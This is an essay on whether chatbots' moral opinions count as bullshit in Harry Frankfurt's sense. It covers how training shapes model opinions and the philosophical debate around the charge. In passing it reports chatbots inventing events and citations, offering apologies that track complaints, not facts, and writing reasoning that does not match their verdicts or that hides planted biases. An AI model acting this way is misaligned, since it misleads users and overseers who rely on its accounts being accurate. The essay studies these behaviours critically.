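# Frankfurt's concept of bullshit and the moral opinions of language models

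## Frankfurt's concept and how a chatbot comes to voice a moral opinion

In philosophy, bullshit is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The definition comes from *On Bullshit* (2005), a short book by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt that first appeared as an essay in 1986. Several philosophers have argued that the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fits this definition because the models generate likely text, which need not be true.

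The usual examples of chatbot bullshit are factual, such as an invented citation or a wrong date. But people also ask chatbots whether it is wrong to eat meat or to lie to a dying parent, and chatbots often answer. It is harder to say whether those answers are bullshit, partly because people disagree about whether there is any moral truth to be concerned with. To judge such an answer, a reader needs to know exactly what Frankfurt means by bullshit and something about how the chatbot produced the answer.

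### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt's best-known example is a story told by Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. Pascal had just had her tonsils out, and when Wittgenstein called on her she croaked that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt suspects that the remark may have been a joke that misfired, and he finds it absurdly intolerant if it was not. He takes the story at face value anyway, because Wittgenstein seems to have objected to Pascal describing a feeling so specifically without caring whether the description was accurate, when accuracy matters in that sort of statement. She was not lying, since she did feel bad, and she had not made a careless slip. In Frankfurt's phrase, "she is not even trying" to get it right. He takes this indifference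 to how things really are to be the essence of bullshit.

A liar cannot be indifferent in this way. Someone who lies about having twenty dollars in his pocket must think he knows what is in the pocket, and he must fit the falsehood to whatever else his listener knows. The bullshitter doesn't have to do either, and can make up the context as well. Frankfurt adds that most people treat a statement's falsity as a reason not to make it, though often a weak one. Falsity is a reason in favor for the rare liar Augustine described, who lies for the pleasure of it, and no reason either way for the bullshitter.

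So bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and defective only in how it was made. Prospect's *It’s all bullshit* (2025), an essay on the book's anniversary edition, concludes that when bullshit is true, it is true only by luck. This makes it hard to tell from a chatbot's accuracy whether it is bullshitting, because its correct answers may be luck and honest speakers make mistakes too.

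Frankfurt holds that the bullshitter is not only indifferent to truth but also "misrepresents what he is up to," which he calls the one feature a bullshitter cannot lack. He gives the example of a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator does not much care what the audience believes about American history. He wants them to think of him as a patriot, and he hides that purpose behind what sounds like a description of the country. In a bull session, by contrast, friends try out opinions on religion or sex to hear how they sound. Concern for truth constrains their talk very little, but everyone present knows this, so nobody is faking anything and Frankfurt does not count it as bullshit. If every user took a chatbot's moral remarks as try-outs, the remarks would be closer to a bull session than to the oration.

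Frankfurt's essay leaves unclear what to call speech by someone who is indifferent to truth but is not trying to mislead anyone about that indifference. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater later called such speech soft bullshit and used hard bullshit for speech intended to mislead.

Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lies. He argues that a liar, like an honest speaker, attends to the facts, but does so to hide them. A bullshitter ignores the facts, and a person who talks that way for long enough may lose the habit of attending to them. This argument does not apply well to chatbots. A conversation does not ordinarily change a model's parameters, so the model has no habit that could decay as it talks. If chatbot bullshit weakens anyone's concern for truth, it will mostly be its readers' concern.

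Frankfurt's account of where bullshit comes from carries over to chatbots much better. He writes that bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about things they do not know, as when citizens feel obliged to have opinions on everything. He expects the worst from someone who feels bound, as a conscientious moral agent, to evaluate events in all parts of the world. A chatbot comes closer to that position than any person has, because hundreds of millions of users can ask it to evaluate anything.

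### From next-word prediction to an opinion

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers begin by training it on an enormous body of writing. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable in that context. This procedure does not check whether the text is true, so the model is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. The finished model may still contain information about what is true, since it is hard to predict text about farming well without encoding a good deal about farms.

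To write an answer, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats, a process called sampling. Suppose the text so far is "I think eating factory-farmed meat is" and the model gives "wrong" a probability of, say, 0.7 and "fine" a probability of 0.3. About three runs in ten will then produce "fine." Developers can make the probabilities more or less even with a setting called temperature, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 0.5$ the same two words get about 0.84 and 0.16. The rest of the answer is conditional on the word drawn, so a run that produces "fine" will probably go on to give reasons why eating such meat is fine. Many recent models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, so the verdict rarely depends on one draw, but the program samples the reasoning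 in the same way.

A model fresh from this first stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by further training, which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, divide into two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program raises the probability of good responses in a collection of example dialogues. After that comes training on preferences, of which the best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They then adjust the chatbot to make the following quantity as large as possible:

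$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the chatbot's answers. The second term penalizes moving the chatbot's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ far from its starting probabilities $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with a weight $\beta$ that the developers choose. The score estimates how highly people would rate an answer, so truth affects it only to the extent that raters notice and reward it.

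Companies also train models on written principles. Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution for its model Claude. To produce training material, Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes responses that fit it, and ranks possible responses. Claude thus does some of the work that human raters do in RLHF. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable document, which makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI is more guarded about ethics, writing that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree." Both companies present their documents as targets that the models do not always meet.

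Fine-tuning data strongly influences the opinions a model expresses, at least in small models. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on each of two popular collections of dialogues, WildChat and Alpaca, which people normally use to teach models to follow instructions, not to shape their opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, and Alpaca consists of machine-written instructions and responses. The researchers then asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. On immigration, WildChat raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The collections lean the same way, with 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral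 and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive.

Preference training on two standard datasets then changed these stances much less, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style, though one method still raised support on climate change by 0.27. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite stances, some methods of preference training changed the model's stances a lot.

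Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then counted how often the trained model sided with each group. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models sided with the better-represented group more often than its share of the data. On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction but by less. Having the models reason before answering brought their answers roughly in line with the proportions in the data, so the answers still depended on the mixture.

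These experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters and much simpler training than a commercial chatbot receives. Still, they identify one cause of the opinion, the number of examples of it that the training data happened to contain, and this has no evident connection with whether the opinion is correct. That supports the charge of bullshit but does not settle it. People also get many of their moral views from whatever was common where they grew up, and we do not conclude from this alone that they do not care whether those views are right.

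### What counts as a moral opinion

To assert something, such as "The door is shut", is to put it forward as true. "Shut the door" cannot be an assertion, because a command is neither true nor false. Philosophers call a sentence truth-apt if it can be true or false. "There are nine million cows in this country" is truth-apt even if the number is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether "Eating meat is wrong" is truth-apt, although it is also a declarative sentence.

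A moral opinion here means a statement in the model's own voice that something is right, wrong, good, bad, permitted or required. A survey of what utilitarians and Kantians have held about animals does not count, and neither does an answer to a purely factual question. Bhatia and colleagues draw a similar line between asking what the current immigration rate is and asking whether a country should stop immigration. Many of the answers they classify as neutral would contain no moral opinion in this sense, and a chatbot that sticks to such answers is much less open to the charge.

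Suppose the chatbot does commit itself. A user asks whether eating meat is wrong, and it replies, "I think eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, because it causes suffering most people could avoid causing." The reply narrows the question from meat in general to factory-farmed meat without saying so, as a careful person might. It is not a typical answer. When *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested a range of models on statements that discriminate against animals, the models recognized 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. For statements about using animals for meat, the latter figure was 28%, the lowest for any use.

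The reply includes the factual claim that eating this meat causes suffering most people could avoid causing. Whether that is true depends on how farms treat animals, whether one buyer's choices affect how many animals farms raise, and what other food people can get and afford. Evidence from outside the conversation bears on each of these. If the charge of bullshit holds here, it holds for the same reason it did for Pascal, who gave a definite description without attending to whether it was accurate.

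The reply also contains a moral claim, that eating this meat is wrong. The word "because" belongs partly with this claim, since it commits the reply to the principle that causing avoidable suffering counts heavily against an act. Someone could accept every fact about farms and still reject the principle, or think that other considerations outweigh it. And if moral sentences cannot be true or false, it is unclear what it would mean to be unconcerned with the truth of this one.

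Taken literally, "I think" reports the speaker's opinion, though in conversation it often only softens what follows. That report is accurate only if the speaker has an opinion, and a model that answers "fine" on three runs out of ten gives some reason to doubt that it has one. Deleting the phrase would not quite remove the problem. Frankfurt points out that a man who says he has twenty dollars in his pocket states nothing about his own mind, yet gives his listener good reason to suppose he believes it. In the same way, "Eating factory-farmed meat is wrong" would suggest a belief, though it would not state one outright as "I think" does.

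The charge may hold for one of these parts and not another. Suppose the factual claim about suffering reflects what the training text reliably records about farms, but "I think" appears only because opinions were phrased that way in the example dialogues. Then the report about the speaker may be bullshit even though the claim about suffering is not. Conversely, a model might give the same verdict however users word the question, so that "I think" describes something stable in it, but support that verdict with a claim about farms that has no basis in its training.

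## Stating the charge against moral opinions

Critics were calling ChatGPT a bullshitter within weeks of its release in November 2022, but most later writers respond to "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), in which Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguished soft from hard bullshit. They do not discuss moral opinions. Their examples are factual, such as the legal brief in which a lawyer cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They object mainly to AI companies calling such errors "hallucinations," because hallucinating means misperceiving something and a language model perceives nothing. It generates false sentences by the same process as true ones. They conclude that the fault lies in this process, so a model is bullshitting even when it gets things right.

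### The argument about ChatGPT

Hicks, Humphries and Slater call any utterance bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. Only the hard kind also requires that the speaker intend to mislead the audience about their agenda. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, illustrates the hard kind with politicians much like Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator. The paper supports the soft kind with advertising, which Frankfurt treats as a classic source of bullshit. Marlboro advertisements suggested that smokers were as brave as cowboys. Nobody expected the advertisers to believe this, so it is odd to accuse them of hiding their agenda, but the message is surely bullshit. Pascal's remark about the run-over dog is another example of the soft kind, since she was hardly trying to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew about dogs.

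"Utterance" presumably means assertion here, as Wyatt notes in *Output first*, a talk on the debate. Questions are neither true nor false, so someone who asks one is indifferent to its truth, but that doesn't make the question bullshit. Restricting the term to assertions matters for ethics because some philosophers deny that moral sentences are ordinary assertions.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it trivially does not intend to convey truths, and they take this to make it indifferent to truth. If it does have intentions, they argue that these would match its design, and that its developers designed it to produce text that people cannot tell from human writing. Such a system aims to be convincing, not accurate. Good human bullshit also contains some truth, so ChatGPT can be a bullshitter even if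 true sentences are more likely continuations than false ones, as they may well be if people are right more often than not.

An obvious objection is that a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that a rock produces no text. A book may contain bullshit, but a person wrote it. ChatGPT composes new sentences that look like assertions, and its developers built it to make them persuasive, but neither its users nor its designers choose the words.

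This reply deals with rocks and books but not with pocket calculators. A calculator has no intentions, yet nobody calls it bullshit when it displays 56 for 7 × 8. The natural explanation is that engineers designed it to give correct answers. If so, a lack of intentions is not enough to establish indifference to truth, and the argument depends in both cases on what the developers designed ChatGPT to do. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) makes a similar point with a compass, which responds only to a magnetic field and still helps people find geographic north.

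Hicks, Humphries and Slater also consider whether the real bullshitter is the user. A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay does not care whether it is true and wants the marker to think that an attentive person wrote it. On this view, ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine" that the student uses. The linguist Mark Liberman reached a similar view in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a Language Log post about their paper, calling such systems "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy." People can also use a pen to bullshit, and nobody calls a pen a bullshit machine, but ChatGPT picks the words itself, so the three philosophers place it somewhere between a pen and a human bullshitter. The student example does not carry over well to moral advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to put a parent in a care home usually wants the right answer and is not trying to fool anyone, so if the reply is bullshit,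 the user is not the reason.

Their argument that ChatGPT is a hard bullshitter is more tentative, because it requires ChatGPT to have something like an intention to mislead. They suggest that its function may give it one. Its training resembled artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind hold that selection can give a thing a purpose in much the way that intentions do. ChatGPT's purpose would then be to seem like an ordinary conversational partner with beliefs and aims of its own. They also appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we explain and predict a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They argue that someone who assumes ChatGPT wants to tell the truth will often predict its behavior wrongly, that someone who thinks it hallucinates will waste effort correcting its inputs, and that treating it as a hard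 bullshitter gives better predictions of when it will make things up.

The claim that chatbots' purpose is to pass for human is now hard to maintain, because they generally tell users who ask that they are AI programs, and most users know it anyway. But a chatbot may still give the impression that it has beliefs, as it does when it says "I think eating factory-farmed meat is wrong."

### What has changed since 2023

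The claim about design rests on a description of how ChatGPT worked in about 2023, in which researchers train a model to predict the next word and the rest of its training hardly matters. This description was incomplete even then, because OpenAI had used human feedback to train ChatGPT from its first release. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step, and doubt that it will completely solve the accuracy problem. Many models now reason this way before they answer. They also report that connecting a model to a search engine or to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha helps only moderately, partly because GPT-4 often failed to put problems in a form that Wolfram Alpha could use. Chatbots now routinely search the web and run code.

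Developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, and reward correct answers. This change matters more to the argument because truth then affects training directly, not only through raters' preferences. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, whose objection Wyatt summarizes, say that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to truth is misleading.

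That objection is strong for arithmetic and much weaker for ethics. There is no agreed answer to whether eating meat is wrong, so developers have to rely on raters' preferences or written principles. *The Polite Liar* (2025) restates the charge for models trained on human preferences. It calls their condition "structural indifference" because rewarding fluency, helpfulness and tone does nothing to push a model toward accuracy. This goes too far, since raters sometimes notice errors and mark them down, but they cannot look up a moral verdict the way they can look up a date.

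### The moral version

Nobody seems to have published the charge against moral opinions as a worked-out argument. The nearest thing is a passing remark by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a psychology experiment. They write that if language models "convincingly bullshit about morality," people may accept inaccurate or unhelpful moral advice. They do not spell out what would make a moral answer bullshit, so the following argument is a reconstruction:

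1. To voice a moral opinion is to present oneself as having considered whether the act is wrong.
2. The question of whether the act is wrong did not govern the process that produced the chatbot's opinion.
3. Speech is bullshit if it presents the speaker as having considered a question that did not govern how the speech came about.
4. So the chatbot's moral opinion is bullshit.

Premise 1 requires more than soft bullshit does, since soft bullshit requires only indifference. Without this premise, the argument would condemn a person rehearsing a script, who is indifferent to the truth of the lines but, as Routledge observes, is hardly bullshitting. It would also condemn a chatbot that writes a villain's speech because a user asked for one. "Considered" has to mean something fairly minimal here, because people often voice quick moral opinions. They need not have deliberated, but they do imply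 that they have taken some account of what the act involves. Premise 1 also does not require an intention to mislead. A rejection letter that begins "After careful consideration" presents the sender as having considered the application, even if a clerk mailed it without a thought.

In premise 2, a question governs a process if the considerations relevant to its answer determine the process's output. Suppose the user adds that the meat came from a cow that lived well and died of old age. This removes the suffering that the chatbot gave as its reason, so a process governed by the question should produce a different verdict or at least a different reason. If the user adds only that he lives in Texas, the verdict should stay the same.

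Haas and colleagues have recently raised a closely related worry. They distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as producing them "for morally appropriate reasons." They also describe the facsimile problem. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains it, a language model's architecture does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. This claim is weaker than premise 2 because it allows that the process may resemble that reasoning in some models or on some questions.

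*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on premise 2. The 13 models it tested overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages in the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scheme of moral development, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles and which few adults reach. They did so regardless of model size or prompt style, and some chose actions that did not fit their justifications. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that alignment training taught the models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it. It describes this inference as only correlational. Uniform language is also weak evidence for premise 2, because a judge who always cites the constitution may still decide each case on its merits. The mismatch between justification and action is stronger evidence, but only some of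 the models showed it.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) also offers evidence against the premise. Frontier models wrote guides for scoring analyses of moral cases, and these guides captured 83–89% of the considerations in guides written by humans. A process that identifies the relevant features of a case this well is not wholly detached from the moral question. Still, a model could list the right considerations and then reach a verdict that does not depend on them.

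Premise 3 replaces Frankfurt's concern for truth with attention to a question, so that the argument does not assume that moral opinions can be true. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) consider a similar extension in *Chatbot apologies*. In one of their examples, a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that the surgeon in a story was a man, and Gemini apologized for "a subconscious bias on my part." Magnus and colleagues are willing to call such apologies bullshit informally, because chatbots tend to apologize when a user complains, whether or not the complaint has any basis. But they find that the charge in Frankfurt's exact sense "doesn't stick," because an apology can only be sincere or insincere, not accurate or inaccurate. The concept would have to be broadened to cover indifference to the moral record, meaning the facts about what wrong was done and by whom. It needs less broadening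 to cover moral opinions, which at least have the form of statements and are usually about an act rather than the chatbot itself.

### Why moral opinions invite the charge

If Frankfurt is right that people produce bullshit when they have to speak about things they do not know, moral opinion is an obvious place to look for it. His conscientious moral agent lacks facts about distant parts of the world, but a chatbot can lack facts about a single household. Aharoni and colleagues give the example of asking a chatbot whether it is wrong to lock a four-year-old in her room during a timeout. The answer depends on how long the door stays locked and whether the child is frightened. A grandparent would know this or ask, but the chatbot has this information only if the parent supplies it.

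A chatbot can also ask questions or decline to answer, but early ChatGPT often did neither. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023) found that ChatGPT readily gave moral advice and contradicted itself on the same issue. The advice still influenced users' judgments, by more than they realized.

Frankfurt also names a deeper cause, the skeptical view that we have no reliable access to an objective reality. People who accept this view, he writes, stop trying to describe the world correctly and try to be honest about themselves instead. He thinks this makes no sense, since facts about ourselves are no more solid than other facts, and he concludes the book by saying that "sincerity itself is bullshit." Falling back on sincerity is especially tempting in ethics, where many people doubt that there is anything to describe correctly. "I think it's wrong" then looks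 safer than "It's wrong," because it claims only to report the speaker's view. But a chatbot may have no settled view to report, so "I think it's wrong" may be the riskier claim for it to make.

### Where the moral case is stronger and weaker

Moral bullshit is harder to catch than factual bullshit. The judge in the case of the invented citations could establish that the court decisions did not exist, but there is no record of which acts are wrong. Readers' impressions are a poor substitute, because a skilled bullshitter and a careful reasoner would both make a good impression. Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint for drug money, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and an undergraduate the other. Before learning that a computer had written any of them, the participants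 rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. People generally regard all ten acts as wrong, by moral standards or by convention, so the ratings mostly reflect how well each passage explained a verdict that few would dispute.

Moral advice may also get less scrutiny than it should. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* points out that a view on potato chip flavors feels subjective, while "stealing is bad" feels definitive, so advice with a lot of moral justification can seem especially compelling. Developers also cannot reward correct moral verdicts unless they have some way to identify them. These points suggest that bullshit would persist longer in ethics than elsewhere, but they do not show that any particular moral opinion is bullshit.

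A moral opinion also seems to commit the person who gives it. If a friend tells you that it would be wrong to cut off your brother, you can ask what she would do in your place, and you will think less of her advice if she has cut off her own brother over something trivial. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on who makes it. He says machines cannot stand behind their words because they do not have lives that could show they understand what is at stake. *The Testimony Gap* (2025), which Sparrow co-wrote, applies the same requirement to testimony in general, since speakers are responsible for the quality of what they tell us. If that is right, a chatbot's statement about the boiling point of water lacks this backing too. That matters little to a reader who just wants to know the boiling point, but someone who asks for a moral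 opinion often wants to know what somebody is prepared to stand by.

How much this matters depends on which part of the answer the reader relies on. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that users can treat a chatbot's factual statements as make-believe assertions, because the pretense helps them learn about the world. Pretending that a chatbot has really apologized has no such use, because it leads only to more make-believe about the chatbot. A reader can treat "Eating factory-farmed meat is wrong" as a claim about meat and assess it, but "I think" is useful only if the model really does have a stable view.

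The charge is also weaker against moral opinions than against factual claims because a chatbot usually gives reasons for a moral opinion, and readers can assess them. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts that language models bullshit but argues that we can still learn from them. He imagines standing in front of Monet's paintings of haystacks and remarking, to sound clever, that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the village and sees that it does. When he confesses that he was bullshitting, she can keep her new opinion of the painting because it no longer depends on his word. If he had made up how many hours he slept last night, she would have had nothing to examine. Landes thinks moral arguments can be examined like the painting, and gives an argument against eating meat as one example.

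A reader can check the moral principle in such an argument by reflection, but not the factual claims about farms. A good argument also doesn't refute premise 2, since Landes's remark about the village was correct but was still bullshit when he made it. The stated reasons are not always the ones that produced the verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* cites work in which Turpin and colleagues planted biases that models' written reasoning rationalized without mentioning. The stated reasons can therefore help a reader decide whether eating meat is wrong, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot was bullshitting.

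### What each reply denies

Some critics of the charge reply that bullshit requires intentions, which programs lack. This is mainly an objection to premise 1 of the reconstructed argument, because something without intentions arguably cannot present itself as having considered anything. Fisher (2024) offers a way around this difficulty in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, which counts issuing a claim without first assessing whether it is true or false as bullshitting. Routledge's version of the reply instead challenges premise 3. He holds that bullshit requires an ulterior motive, so inattention to the question alone would not be enough, even in a human speaker.

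The reply that moral claims are neither true nor false is compatible with premises 1 and 2. An expressivist, who thinks that moral sentences express attitudes, can agree that a person who calls meat-eating wrong implies that they have considered the matter, and may also agree that a chatbot's process involves no such consideration. But she can deny premise 3 by arguing that Frankfurt's concept applies only where there is a truth to be indifferent to. Gunkel and Coghlan reject premise 3 for a different reason, since they would identify bullshit by the faults of the output rather than by how it was produced.

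Those who reply that training instills concern for accuracy deny premise 2. Experiments can test this reply more directly than the others, because researchers can change the facts of a case and see whether the model's verdict changes too. Training may also instill this concern in some models but not others, or in a single model on questions about lying but not on questions about meat.

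## Does the charge need a speaker with intentions?

A common reply to the charge is that a chatbot has no mind and so cannot bullshit, any more than it can lie. This reply can be read as any of three arguments. The first is that someone who shrugs at a question has an attitude to it, so a program with no attitudes would not be indifferent to truth in that sense. The second is that a program without intentions says nothing, so it cannot say anything indifferently. The third is that bullshit involves deception, as when Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator tries to mislead his audience about what he is up to, and trying requires an intention.

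The point about deception is the easiest to grant. It rules out hard bullshit, unless a program's function can substitute for an intention. It doesn't affect the charge of soft bullshit or the reconstructed argument about moral opinions, because neither requires an intention to mislead.

Fisher (2024) notes that a critic could insist that indifference requires an actual attitude toward truth, but for the sake of argument she accepts the view of Hicks, Humphries and Slater that lacking one is enough. This view fits at least one of Frankfurt's own cases. Fania Pascal probably never asked herself whether she knew how a run-over dog feels, and she did not have to consider the question and dismiss it to count as unconcerned with the truth. But she was capable of caring about the truth, and it is disputed whether chatbots are.

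Fisher thinks the point about speech is harder to answer. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi," but neither has said anything, because on the standard view saying something takes the right kind of intention. If chatbots lack intentions too, calling them bullshitters is a category mistake. Switching to another definition of bullshit does not help much. Philosophers have defined it as speaking without adequate evidence, with indifference toward inquiry, or with too little concern for the audience, but they all assumed a speaker with a mind.

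### Fisher's repair

Fisher responds by redefining bullshit without referring to mental states. She first distinguishes a chatbot from the wind, much as Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish ChatGPT from a rock. If a user asks for the capital of France and ChatGPT outputs "The capital of France is Paris," that sentence plays the same part in the conversation as a person's answer would.

She therefore replaces "saying something" with issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt, which means producing a sentence that can be true or false when the user wants reliable information. Made-up details in a short story do not count, because someone who asks for a story does not want reliable information. She replaces indifference with the absence of a check, so what matters is whether information that would confirm or refute the sentence constrains the model's output. A model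 engages in mindless bullshitting when it issues the sentence "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity."

By this definition, a model that only predicts the next word is bullshitting even when it produces "Paris." In Fisher's main example, from October 2023, she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such event. ChatGPT replied that in the summer of 1992 Major stepped too close to a pond while shaking hands at a local event, fell in, and climbed out soaked and smiling in front of the photographers. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of the incident and that she might be misremembering.

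It looked to her as if ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she adds in a footnote that it probably had not, since other users were still getting false stories from similar prompts. The example illustrates what a check would achieve, but it is not evidence of one, because a program can generate a denial, like a story, without checking whether it is true.

For a real check, the system might compare a finished draft with material online before showing it, and remove or flag whatever does not match. Or it might recognize a factual question at the start and pass it to other software. Fisher thinks ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting when it sends a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram Alpha, which computes the answer from their coordinates. Factual answers that chatbots take from web searches would often pass this test too.

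She sets the standard low on purpose. The answer doesn't have to be true or come from good sources, because people who voice false or poorly supported beliefs are not bullshitters for doing so. Even a system that released only the drafts it classified as false would escape the charge. It would be closer to a liar, which fits Frankfurt's view that liars attend to the truth.

Fisher moves between two tests that can give different results. One is whether relevant information constrains the output, and the other is whether the model has a verification procedure. Most people asked for the capital of France answer from memory without verifying anything. They are not bullshitting, because what they learned constrains what they say. A model with the same fact stored in its parameters may be in a similar position, even without a verification procedure. The constraint test is therefore better, but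 it is harder to apply because it requires knowing what would have changed the answer.

### What would verify "factory farming is wrong"?

Fisher has in mind questions about matters of public record. Suppose, for now, that someone who asks whether factory farming is wrong also wants an answer that can be true or false. A search can check the factual part of the reply, such as how much room a hen has or how farmers slaughter pigs, but the verdict on whether factory farming is wrong needs some other kind of check.

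The system could compare the verdict with what other people have written. If it finds that most ethicists who discuss factory farming condemn it, that directly verifies a claim about ethicists. It also supports the verdict if their agreement is evidence that factory farming is wrong, and people do rely on moral testimony in this way. A Catholic who asks her priest about a medical treatment and repeats his answer is not bullshitting, whether or not the priest is a good source. Fisher's standard is low enough that even a poor source might meet it. But the comparison has to be able to count against the draft. The web contains articles on both sides of almost every contested moral question, so a system that cites only those that agree with its draft has not checked the verdict.

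The system could also compare the verdict with principles, such as the written ones that some developers use in training. Suppose one of them is that causing avoidable suffering counts heavily against a practice. The system can then work through whether factory farming causes suffering, whether people could avoid it, and whether anything outweighs it, and might reject the draft as a result. It takes the principle itself for granted, as people usually do. The kind of principle also matters, because checking that a verdict complies with company policy does not necessarily check whether it is true. For example, a company rule against taking sides on divisive topics would also block "factory farming is wrong", but for a reason unrelated to whether it is wrong.

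Comparison with similar cases comes closest to how moral philosophers work. Someone who thinks it wrong to keep dogs in the conditions in which farmers keep pigs, but acceptable to keep pigs that way, must either find a relevant difference between the animals or change one of the verdicts. John Rawls called the result of adjusting principles and particular verdicts to each other reflective equilibrium. This gives no independent view of the moral facts, but people have no such view either, and if one were required, everyone's moral opinions would count as bullshit. However, a single model would supply all the verdicts, so comparing them resembles Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. If the model's training skewed its verdict on pigs, the same training may have skewed its verdict on dogs.

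A model that reasons before it answers can write out any of these comparisons. On Fisher's account, that would be enough to stop the mindless bullshitting only if the comparison could have changed the verdict. A paragraph on the other side's arguments doesn't meet this condition if the model would reach the same conclusion whatever the paragraph contained.

### Functions, motives and the people behind the model

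In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that Fisher does not fully answer Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms. Their case rests largely on what ChatGPT is for, so Routledge turns to philosophical theories of function. He draws on Larry Wright, who held in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it explains why we have them. Routledge also draws on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who tie an artifact's function to a plan for using it, which designers work out and pass on to users.

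Neither theory requires the artifact to have a mind, so a device with no grasp of truth could still have the function of helping people find it. Routledge makes this point with his compass comparison, which he illustrates with a model that continues the phrase "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and." The most probable next word also makes the sentence true. How reliably this happens depends on the training data and fine-tuning, but he thinks it is misleading to call such a system indifferent to truth.

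This works for some moral sentences. After "Torturing a child for fun is," the most probable continuation is presumably some form of "wrong." But after "Factory farming is," the probabilities reflect disagreement among the people who wrote the training text. The compass comparison also requires an independent way to measure error. Navigators can find geographic north by other means, such as the stars, and measure how far a compass needle strays from it. Nobody has a similar way to measure how far a model's verdicts stray from the moral truth.

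On Wright's theory of function, it matters why the model tends to condemn factory farming. An attempt at moral accuracy is part of the explanation if raters rewarded such answers because they had thought about the issue and judged the answers right, but not if they rewarded them for sounding kind. On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, it matters what the developers offer the model for. A company that sells a chatbot for drafting emails and writing code, and says nothing about moral guidance, has not given it the function of a moral guide, even if a million people use it as one.

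Routledge argues that bullshit requires an ulterior motive. He bases this on Frankfurt's moral purpose, since the motive is what makes the bullshitter a threat to respect for truth. He holds that chatbots have no such motive. He grants that they have biases, some of them from their owners' politics, but says that bias need not involve indifference to truth. That much is right, since a zealot can be very biased and still care intensely about being right.

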